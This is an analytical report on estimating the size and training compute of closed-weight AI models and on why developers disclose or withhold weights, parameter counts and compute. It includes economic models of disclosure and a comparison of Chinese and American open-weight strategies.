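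Such choices can change the timing without any change in size. GPT-6.1 Sol took 77 percent longer than GPT-6 Sol to start answering a prompt of about 50,000 tokens, but 13 percent less time for one of about 850,000. Someone who tested only one of these lengths might conclude that OpenAI had made the model larger or smaller, depending on the length. Epoch AI also found a lot of random variation, which it thinks comes largely from requests waiting in queues or going to different machines.

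### Training compute

Training compute is harder to infer from a finished model than size is. Epoch AI estimates it from whatever information is available, which varies widely among the 33 models it lists as probably having taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The list includes only models released by mid-2025.

When a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, or the number of chips and the training time, Epoch AI uses the formulas described earlier. It can sometimes work from scattered statements instead. xAI published no compute figure for Grok 3, but the company and Elon Musk said enough about the chips and the schedule for Epoch AI to make an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it classes as high-precision.

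Outsiders can also use training costs to estimate compute. Epoch AI calculated the chip-hours used for the first Mistral Large from its reported training cost and the price of renting chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate its training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

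Some estimates are based on other estimates. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of the compute used for GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 40 percent of that is 8.4 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 10²⁵ because Inflection had reported that much for the previous, less capable version.

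If a developer reveals nothing useful, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve matches the closed-weight model's score. The final estimate is the median across tests. This method produced the estimates of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o.

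Epoch AI tested the method by estimating the training compute of models for which the true figure is known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

The error for DeepSeek-V2 points to a general weakness. Training becomes more efficient over time, so a curve based on older models gives overestimates for newer ones. For this reason Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also doesn't use the method for models that reason at length before answering, as almost all leading models now do, because the extra computation raises their scores. Eight models in the list, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch AI included them because they performed at least as well as earlier models above 10²⁵ FLOP or because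 their developers had plenty of chips.

In its larger database, Epoch AI labels each estimate by how far off it might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these are 90 percent ranges, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one estimate in ten. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP has a range of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. Readers can easily miss this uncertainty when a chart or article gives the number without its label.

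An estimate of how two models compare can be more reliable than the estimate for either one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* relies partly on OpenAI's situation: scaling up the later training of GPT-5 would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something. The comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5.

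Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented estimates of the total computing capacity available to five leading developers. These estimates put an upper limit on how large a training run could have been, but they don't show how a company divided its chips between training one model, running experiments and serving customers.

### What the estimates can support

The table compares the published estimates for four closed-weight models. The "Factual recall, corrected" column shows the original estimates after the two researchers corrected them.

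| Model | Speed and price (Erdil) | Factual recall, original (Li) | Factual recall, corrected | Factual recall, revised (Li) | Memorized texts, minimum (Nikolić) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 720 billion | – | – | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 trillion | – | 405 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 5.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 433 billion |
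| GPT-5.5 | – | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion | – |

The estimates for GPT-4o are compatible within their margins of error. Erdil's estimate, which could be off by a factor of two, spans 100 to 400 billion parameters, and Li's original range starts at 241 billion. GPT-4o probably has a few hundred billion parameters, and readers can reasonably dismiss a rumor that it has 10 billion or 10 trillion. A few trillion is a fair guess for GPT-5.5, but the evidence is weaker because all three figures come from versions of the same test.

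The methods can sometimes rank models by size, mainly models from the same company. Nikolić's bounds put Claude Opus above Sonnet and Sonnet above Haiku, which fits how Anthropic presents and prices them. Successive versions of a model are harder to rank. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while Li's original estimate falls from 158 to 65 billion, probably because the newer model refuses more often. In Li's original results, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks above Opus 4.6 when both answer immediately and below it when both reason first.

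Rankings across companies are even less reliable. Nikolić's formula gave WizardLM-2, with 176 billion parameters, a higher estimate than a Mistral model with 675 billion. The error is visible only because both models have public weights.

None of the methods can show whether a developer's stated parameter count is accurate to within 20 percent, or whether a model is slightly above or below a legal threshold for training compute. Outsiders also cannot turn a size estimate into a compute estimate, because the tests of recall and memorization do not reveal the number of active parameters or training tokens.

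All of these methods also rely on open-weight models. Li, Nikolić, and Ellis and colleagues calibrated theirs on such models, and Epoch AI used them to check its test-score method. Erdil started from GPT-4, but he too cited small open-weight models that had outperformed it as evidence that leading models were shrinking. A closed-weight model may differ from all of these in its training data, its design and how readily it answers, and calibrating on open-weight models cannot show how much those differences affect the estimates.

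Larger open-weight models will help with part of this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is much larger than any model in Li's sample and could show whether the line stays straight at that size. Checking an estimate directly requires the developer to release the weights of a model it had kept closed, as xAI did with Grok 2. Nobody has been able to check the estimates for GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 or any Claude model this way.

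## Why developers disclose or withhold

Disclosing weights, parameter counts and training compute has different consequences for a developer. Releasing the weights gives away the product, because anyone who has them can sell the same service. A parameter count is a single number that the developer already knows. Training compute is also one number, but others can use it to estimate what the developer spent and, together with the model's test results, how efficiently the developer trains models. Most of the reasons companies give for secrecy apply better to one of these disclosures than to the others.

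### Reasons to withhold

Developers worry most about helping rivals. A company with a fixed amount of compute must divide it between a larger model and more training tokens, and finding a good division takes many trial runs. If a leading company publishes its active parameters and training tokens, a rival can copy the choice and skip the trials. A compute figure also tells the rival roughly how much it must spend to catch up. The total parameter count alone is much less useful to a rival. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies have invested so much in computing that they now see it as their main advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it.

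Protecting a competitive lead is a good reason for a company to withhold details, but a weaker one from the public's point of view. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count more competition among the benefits of transparency, since the leader's competitors and their customers may gain what the leader loses.

Customers can also use a model's size to estimate what it costs to run. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁷ for a million tokens. A chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take 11 minutes, which costs about 56 cents at $3 per chip-hour. The real cost of generating text is higher because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, but a large customer paying $15 per million tokens would still have a good argument for a discount.

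An early draft of the 2026 IPO filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, put the cost of building the first two clusters at its Colossus II data center at $2.7 million per megawatt, but SpaceX later deleted the figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The filing also disclosed that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and Morningstar used the two numbers to calculate that the rent would cover construction within a month or two. The construction figure probably leaves out the chips, because the agreement covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), and even at $20,000 each they would cost more than five months' rent. Whatever SpaceX's reason for deleting the construction figure, Anthropic could have used it in its next negotiation.

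But Writer publishes the active parameter count of Palmyra X5 and still sells access to it. Customers of companies that host open-weight models can do this arithmetic too. Fear of haggling may make a developer more reluctant to disclose, but it doesn't rule out disclosure.

The risk of misuse is mainly a reason to withhold weights, because knowing a model's parameter count doesn't help anyone write malware. The safety argument for withholding parameter counts and compute figures is less direct: publishing them could help other companies build powerful models sooner, with less time for precautions. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, saying that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Outsiders can hardly test this explanation, because a company that cared only about profit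 would withhold the same information.

Some companies also cite security as a reason for withholding information. A thief would learn little from a parameter count except the approximate size of the files to steal. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both describe how they protect their weights from theft, even though they withhold other information on security grounds. Eight of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index give such descriptions, which the researchers think do little or no harm to security at that level of detail.

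Legal risk discourages developers from disclosing training data more than anything else covered here. Copyright owners have sued several developers, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, so a list of sources could become evidence. Releasing weights carries a similar risk because a plaintiff can use them to test how much of a book the model has memorized. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues ran this kind of test on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and found that it had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. Parameter counts and compute figures provide no evidence of copying, although a compute figure may show that a model is above a legal threshold.

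Documentation also takes work. The companies that wrote reports for the 2025 index had four weeks, plus up to two more on request, to collect answers from different teams and clear them for release. Some depend on a cloud provider for energy figures that their contract may forbid them to publish. The work involved can explain why a report is incomplete, but not why it omits a parameter count.

### Reasons to disclose

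A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks. Wan and colleagues think this is why companies that sell mainly to businesses tend to disclose more, and they quote IBM's advertising, which contrasts its Granite models with models trained on pirated data. But one company declined to take part in the index, saying that this type of transparency is not appropriate for a company focused on businesses. A large customer can ask for documents under a confidentiality agreement, so its demands don't necessarily lead to public disclosure. Such customers are also likely to care more about data and reliability than about training compute.

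Developers may release weights to encourage adoption. When many programmers use a model, they write tools for it and find its faults, and the developer can use their work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in early 2024 that openness also helped recruitment, because researchers want to work on systems that many people will use. Researchers also get credit for papers that others can build on, and few can build on a paper that omits details of the model's architecture, training data and compute.

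Developers can also use figures as advertising. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.576 million for V3 suggested that the company could do more with less, while xAI has promoted its next model as enormous. The standard economic theory of disclosure does not easily explain why one company would advertise a small number and another a large one.

### What silence should mean

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that under certain conditions practically every seller will volunteer information that no law requires, because buyers will treat silence as bad news.

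Suppose companies sell models whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each company can prove its model's quality for free, and customers pay $1 for every point of quality they expect. If all the companies are silent, customers expect the average and pay $50. A company whose model has a quality of 80 can then earn $30 more by proving it, and every other company above 50 also gains by disclosing. Once they all disclose, customers know that a silent company's model is between 0 and 50, and pay only $25 for it. Now the companies between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing, and the price of a silent company's model falls to $12.50. This continues until only the company with the worst model has no reason to disclose.

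Robert Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that the process stops early if disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors can use the information. Suppose it costs $10. A company of quality q then earns q − 10 by disclosing. If all the companies below it are silent, it earns q / 2, their average quality, by joining them. The company on the borderline earns the same either way:

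q − 10 = q / 2, so q = 20

Only companies above 20 disclose. If disclosure costs $30, the threshold rises to 60, and at $50 or more no company discloses. Customers still pay silent companies less than the best of them are worth, but they can no longer assume that a silent company is among the worst.

Verrecchia's version fits the AI industry better, but still not well. Both versions assume that everyone agrees which numbers are good. More training compute may mean a more capable model or a wasteful developer. One customer may take a large parameter count as a sign of knowledge, and another as a sign of high running costs. Customers who don't know which numbers are bad can't treat a missing number as bad news.

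Both versions also assume that companies tell the truth, because customers can check or because lying is punished. Nobody outside the company can check the parameter count of a closed-weight model. Both versions further assume that the seller has the information, which isn't true of companies without reliable energy data. Developers do know the size of their models, so a lack of information can't excuse silence about it.

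Verrecchia assumed that disclosure costs every company the same. In AI it probably costs the leaders more, because their methods are the ones worth copying. If disclosure in the example cost a company 60 percent of its model's value instead of a fixed sum, the best company would earn $40 by disclosing and $50 by staying silent. It would therefore stay silent, and so would every other company. This would fit the 2025 index's finding that companies disclosed least about the models that probably used the most compute.

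Most importantly, customers can judge a model in other ways, such as trying it on their own work and comparing prices. When xAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported test results, speed and a price of $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but no parameter count. A customer choosing between the two models hardly needs that number, so a company loses few sales by keeping it secret.

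The original theory works better for test scores. Higher scores are better, and customers care about the results and can repeat many of the tests. Wan and colleagues found that twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of what their models can do. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear such results could be used against them in court.

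### OpenAI

OpenAI once published a model's parameter count and training compute while withholding its weights. In 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI sold access through an API instead of releasing the weights, explaining that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. None of these is a reason to withhold the parameter count or training compute.

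OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reason for omitting the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. It didn't name the third parties or set a date.

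The same document shows how carefully OpenAI separated what it would publish from what it would not. One of its main results is that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, using the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is training compute, L is the model's error in predicting text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. The largest of these models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI published a chart of the curve but labeled the compute axis in multiples of GPT-4's own compute, so GPT-4 is at 1. Readers learn that the method works, but not how many FLOP any of the models took. A rival would most like to know that number, and it reveals nothing about how someone might misuse GPT-4.

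Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more important of the two reasons, and that safety would matter more later. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI replied that people need to know what data went into a model to judge where it will be biased or unreliable. His argument is strong for data but weaker for parameter counts, because users can learn little from them about where a model will fail.

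Other developers soon did the same. Google had published the size of its PaLM model, 540 billion parameters, in 2022, but two months after GPT-4's release it wrote in the PaLM 2 technical report that it was withholding details of the new model's size and architecture. OpenAI kept to its position. In the 2024 index, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) lists GPT-4's data size as "Not disclosed", and the scorers justified the score of zero by quoting the sentence from OpenAI's 2023 report.

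In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written in January that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. Outsiders could have counted the parameters from the released weights, but OpenAI also volunteered that training the model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If the chips ran at 20 to 60 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, training used between 1.5 and 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI did not give an exact number of training tokens.

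Competition explains this difference fairly well. The open-weight models were weaker than OpenAI's best, so their figures were less useful to rivals. Concern about misuse also affected the decision to release the weights. Before releasing them, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy fell short of the level its safety policy classes as high risk.

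### Meta and Mistral

In a July 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg gave explicitly commercial reasons for releasing Llama's weights. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not hurt its revenue as it would hurt OpenAI's. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's technology, the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. Publishing the models' size and training compute along with the weights added little commercial cost.

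Meta began disclosing less before it stopped releasing the weights of its best models. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models without a technical report. It also announced a third, Llama 4 Behemoth, and disclosed its size (nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active) but did not release its weights. In July Zuckerberg wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

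Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed-weight model but said it hoped to open later versions. It also said that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, but gave no compute figure for Muse Spark. Meta can use a ratio like this to advertise efficiency without disclosing how much compute it used.

Safety may have contributed to the change, but so may Meta's commercial plans. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that giving a model away costs little if the company doesn't plan to sell it. By 2026 Meta was spending far more on AI and offering selected customers access to Muse Spark through an API. Critics had long objected that Meta called Llama open source while restricting its use. The change at least confirms that Meta's openness depended on its strategy.

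Mistral, a French company, sells models but has also released the weights of some. It introduced itself in September 2023 by posting a download link for Mistral 7B, which brought the unknown startup a great deal of attention. By February 2024, when it launched Mistral Large, it was withholding the weights of its best models. It also withheld the weights of Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, but that December it released those of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Mistral said it trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but nobody can estimate the training compute from that without the training time.

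Mistral's return to releasing weights shows that growing companies don't always stay secretive about them. Mistral also publishes selectively. In July 2025 it released a study of the environmental impact of an older model, Mistral Large 2, and estimated that training and 18 months of use had emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Mistral had to measure the model's resource use to make this estimate. The study probably also appealed to European customers and regulators, who are more likely to ask about emissions than about a FLOP count.

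### xAI

Elon Musk often states the sizes of xAI's closed-weight models. At an investment conference in November 2025, he said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. 凤凰网 reports that in April 2026 he said xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5. Grok 5 had not come out by early December.

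The models xAI offered in 2026 seem to be smaller. In June, xAI said it had finished training V9-Medium, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). That was about three times as many as the model it was then offering, which would put the older model at around 500 billion. Musk said that Grok 4.5 was built on the 1.5-trillion-parameter model, as Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported. If Grok 4's underlying model had 3 trillion parameters, either xAI later moved to a smaller one or one of the numbers is wrong. Outsiders can't tell which, because the weights of these models are not public.

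Musk evidently doesn't regard total parameter count as a valuable secret, and he may be right. Rivals learn little from it because it doesn't reveal the number of active parameters or training tokens. It also makes an unreleased model sound impressive to customers, investors and potential employees. SpaceX was vaguer in its filing for investors, saying only that its next generation of models should reach "multiple trillions of parameters", according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Companies can be sued over misleading statements in such filings, which may explain the caution, though executives' public remarks can lead to lawsuits too.

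xAI treats weights differently. It released those of Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, in March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission of openness. It released Grok 2 when that model was about a year old. Old weights still attract attention, and giving them away costs few sales. But xAI published nothing about Grok 2's training compute, although rivals could have learned little from it by then.

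### IBM and the limits of its example

IBM's example shows that a company can disclose a lot about its models and stay in business. IBM publishes the weights, size and training compute of its Granite models, and has said what one of them cost. According to Stanford HAI, it was the only company in the 2025 index to name its licensed data sources, and the only one to give outsiders such as auditors access to the training data.

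IBM has unusually strong reasons to be open about its Granite models. It earns most of its money from software, consulting and hardware, so giving away a small model can help it sell other things. It also promises customers some protection against copyright claims over Granite's output, and documenting the training data makes that promise safer for IBM and more convincing to customers. The details of an 8-billion-parameter model are also of little use to a company training one with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters.

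Stanford HAI concludes from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. The scores do show that nothing common to all AI companies prevents disclosure. But the companies sell different products and have different secrets to protect, so the scores don't show that companies with IBM's incentives would choose differently. Amazon also sells to businesses but disclosed almost nothing about model size or compute, so having business customers isn't enough to explain IBM's level of openness.

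Comparing models from the same company is more informative, since it removes some of the differences between companies.

| Developer and model | Weights | Parameter count | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3 (2020) | Withheld | Published | Published |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Released | Published | Chip-hours only |
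| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Released | Published | Published |
| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Withheld | Withheld | Comparison with Llama 4 only |
| Mistral, Medium 3 (2025) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Mistral, Large 3 (2025) | Released | Published | Number of chips only |
| xAI, Grok 3 (2025) | Withheld | Stated by Musk | Withheld |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 (2025) | Released | Published | Published |

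Companies mostly release weights when doing so loses them few sales or brings them customers in another way. Mistral is the hardest to explain this way, since it sells access to models whose weights it gives away. Releasing a model's weights is only loosely linked to disclosing its training compute. OpenAI published the training compute for GPT-3 without releasing the weights, and Mistral released the weights of Large 3 without publishing the compute.

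Competition may not fully explain why companies withhold figures, since some stay secret after a model is obsolete. OpenAI has still not published the size of GPT-4, although it has replaced the model several times and open-weight models have long since surpassed it. A series of old figures could show rivals how quickly OpenAI was scaling up. The figures could also interest plaintiffs, and each disclosure makes it harder to refuse the next. But the simplest explanation may be that OpenAI has nothing to gain from publishing the number, because customers don't choose a new model by the size of an old one, and loses nothing by keeping it secret.

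## Why weight release differs between countries

As of late 2026, the leading Chinese AI developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba) release the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American ones (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) mostly keep theirs private. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* described the same split a year earlier.

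Anyone can look up the parameter counts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion), but the sizes of the leading American developers' best models remain unknown.

There are exceptions to these national patterns. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, withholds the weights of its Doubao models. Amazon, an American company, released the weights of Ergo in December. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. These exceptions help show whether a company's country or its market position matters more.

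### Giving weights away to gain users

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its director of product, Li Zixuan, has said that the company's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They saw that a company could become famous by giving away its weights and still earn money from its API. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li as saying that a company has to "expand the cake first" and then take a bite. Baidu also switched from closed models to open weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

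Releasing weights for publicity suits a company with few customers. Suppose that release costs a developer a third of its annual API sales, because some customers move to cheaper hosts, but the publicity brings in new business worth $30 million a year. A developer with API sales of $30 million would lose $10 million and come out $20 million ahead, while one with API sales of $3 billion would lose $1 billion for the same gain.

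Chinese models have gained users. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models' share of usage there rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. By mid-2026 they had a majority, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who can switch models easily and care about price, so these figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of all AI use, though they also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

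*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 people had posted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. No other model family on the site had as many, though a modified version can have thousands of users or none.

BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, says that Chinese developers hope to earn money later by selling cloud services and support. Some also want a share of other companies' sales. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign an agreement with it, and that Alibaba has since sought a share of hosts' revenue from Qwen 3.8. Both companies still let people download the weights.

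Companies that are behind their competitors don't always release their weights. Zhipu was behind in 2024 but kept its flagship model closed. Meta and xAI trailed the strongest American developers in 2026 but withheld the weights of their best models.

### Scarce computing capacity

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, largely because of US export controls. Cheung and Wang, citing a page on GitHub, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5 percent of the computing capacity of the United States. They also compare AI spending in 2025, which came to $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology companies and under $40 billion for China's.

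A developer needs chips both to train its next model and to serve customers. If it has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 for training, it has 4,000 left for customers. If customers need 8,000, it must turn half of them away or delay the next model. If it releases the weights, other companies can serve the rest on their own chips. The developer gets little or none of that revenue, but it didn't have the chips to earn it anyway, and those customers build their products on its model instead of a rival's. Webster gives this as one reason Chinese startups release weights.

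The Chinese exceptions fit this explanation fairly well. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so it can serve more users itself and has other services to sell them. Earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and Webster thinks business reasons are the most likely explanation. But Alibaba went back to releasing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8 even though it still had its data centers, so computing capacity can influence the decision but does not determine it alone.

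The shortage may also matter less than it did. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin describes it as "a managed condition rather than a crisis" because Chinese developers have reorganized their work around it. If they keep releasing weights as capacity grows, they must have a reason other than the shortage.

American companies also run short of chips, and Anthropic responded by renting them from SpaceX. A company that is short of chips has a much stronger reason to let others host its model if it can't afford to rent more or can't legally buy them.

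Cheung and Wang add that published weights help Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their chips and software to a popular model. Liang reportedly said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so Huawei has plenty to improve. However, DeepSeek could send Huawei the files privately, so the chipmakers' needs only partly explain why a developer would share its weights with everyone.

### Customers who want their own copy

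Foreign distrust gives Chinese companies a reason to release their models' weights, and American companies mostly don't have that reason at home. Li Zixuan said that Z.ai has to be open to get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An American bank that would never send its records to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers, or to rent it from an American cloud company.

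A Chinese developer loses few sales by letting other companies host its model for customers who would never have used its API. An American developer that released the weights of its best model would lose customers it already has.

Governments also want their own copies of model weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 139 state-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose how, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and four did both. Some but not all of those existing models are Chinese, such as Qwen, on which Singapore's national program is building its flagship model.

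Having a model's weights protects users from losing the current version but doesn't guarantee them the next one. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, compares the spread of Chinese models to China's earlier sales of cheap telecom equipment abroad. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power over its network. A phone network is much harder to replace than a model behind an API, so the comparison works better for a country that builds its software, training courses and chips around one family of models.

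European researchers have the same concern. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that if Europe adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it will only swap dependence on one country for dependence on another. Running a model locally also doesn't remove what its developer trained into it. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights.

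### Encouragement from the Chinese state

Luong writes that China "has opted to go all in" on open-source AI, and plenty of official statements and actions support that reading. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. At the same event, 29 countries joined a new World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China promises to help developing countries get access to AI.

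Some Chinese scholars openly discuss what China gains from releasing model weights. The law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries which accept high-performance open-weight models from China will also accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, which Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules". Cheung and Wang, who quote the phrase, see a parallel with the development bank that China founded a decade earlier, though they consider models easier to provide than loans.

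They also cite domestic security. A government office, bank or military unit that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. That is a good reason for such users to have the weights, but a Chinese company could supply them under contract without releasing them to the rest of the world.

The history doesn't suggest that the government ordered companies to release their weights. Official plans have used the phrase "open source and openness" since 2017, but Zhipu and Baidu kept their leading models closed for years afterward. Li credits DeepSeek with changing Zhipu's policy and doesn't mention the government. ByteDance still withholds its weights. Many early Chinese models were built on Meta's Llama, as Stanford HAI points out, so Chinese developers first saw the benefits of open weights as users. The brief describes state support as substantial but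 not the only cause.

In China, government permission matters more to weight release than government encouragement. Webster argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so officials evidently found the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

### What American companies sell

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money by selling access to their models, and releasing the weights would undercut those sales. American companies that earn their money in other ways release more. Nvidia sells chips, which people need to run models themselves. Amazon rents out servers, so the Ergo model can bring it business even if Amazon earns nothing from the model itself.

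American startups can also choose DeepSeek's strategy. In October 2025 Reflection AI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion by presenting itself as America's open frontier lab, according to State of AI, a site run by investors. Some investors therefore think an American company can make money this way, though the investment doesn't prove they are right.

OpenAI usually keeps its weights private but made a limited exception for its gpt-oss models. They performed close to o4-mini, so they competed with OpenAI's cheaper models at the time and not with its best. Google and Meta have also released open-weight models well below the frontier. The Takshashila Institution found in August 2026 that the open-weight models from Google, Meta and Nvidia trailed the Chinese ones in coding and several other areas.

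### Nationality and market position

| Developer | Country | Main business | Weights of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | Model access | Released |
| Moonshot AI | China | Model access | Released, but large hosts must sign an agreement |
| Z.ai | China | Model access | Released, after a delay for GLM-5.3 |
| Alibaba | China | Online retail and cloud | Withheld for the top Qwen 3.6 model, released for Qwen 3.8 Max |
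| ByteDance | China | Apps and advertising | Withheld |
| Anthropic | US | Model access | Withheld |
| OpenAI | US | Model access | Withheld, though it released weaker models in 2025 |
| Google | US | Advertising and cloud | Withheld, though it releases smaller models |
| Meta | US | Advertising | Withheld since Muse Spark in 2026 |
| Amazon | US | Online retail and cloud | Withheld for Nova Premier in 2025, released for Ergo in 2026 |
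| Nvidia | US | Chips | Released |
| Mistral | France | Model access | Withheld for Medium 3 in 2025, released for Large 3 and Large 4 |

A company's nationality can't explain why its policy changes. Zhipu and Baidu went from closed to open, Meta went from open to closed, and Alibaba closed its best model and then opened the next one, all while staying in the same country. Their products, their competitors and the revenue they expected from an API did change. Alibaba's managers and engineers reportedly argued over this in January 2026, when the engineers wanted to release the weights in full and the managers put more emphasis on API revenue.

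Market position doesn't fully explain the difference between countries. Meta and xAI are in roughly the position where a Chinese company would release its weights, but they don't release theirs. They have more chips than their Chinese competitors, and American customers will use their APIs.

The most likely explanation is that nationality matters mostly because it affects a developer's market position. A Chinese developer is more likely than an American one to be short of chips, to face distrust abroad, and to have few high-paying customers to lose. An American startup with the same problems might well release its weights too, as Reflection AI plans to.

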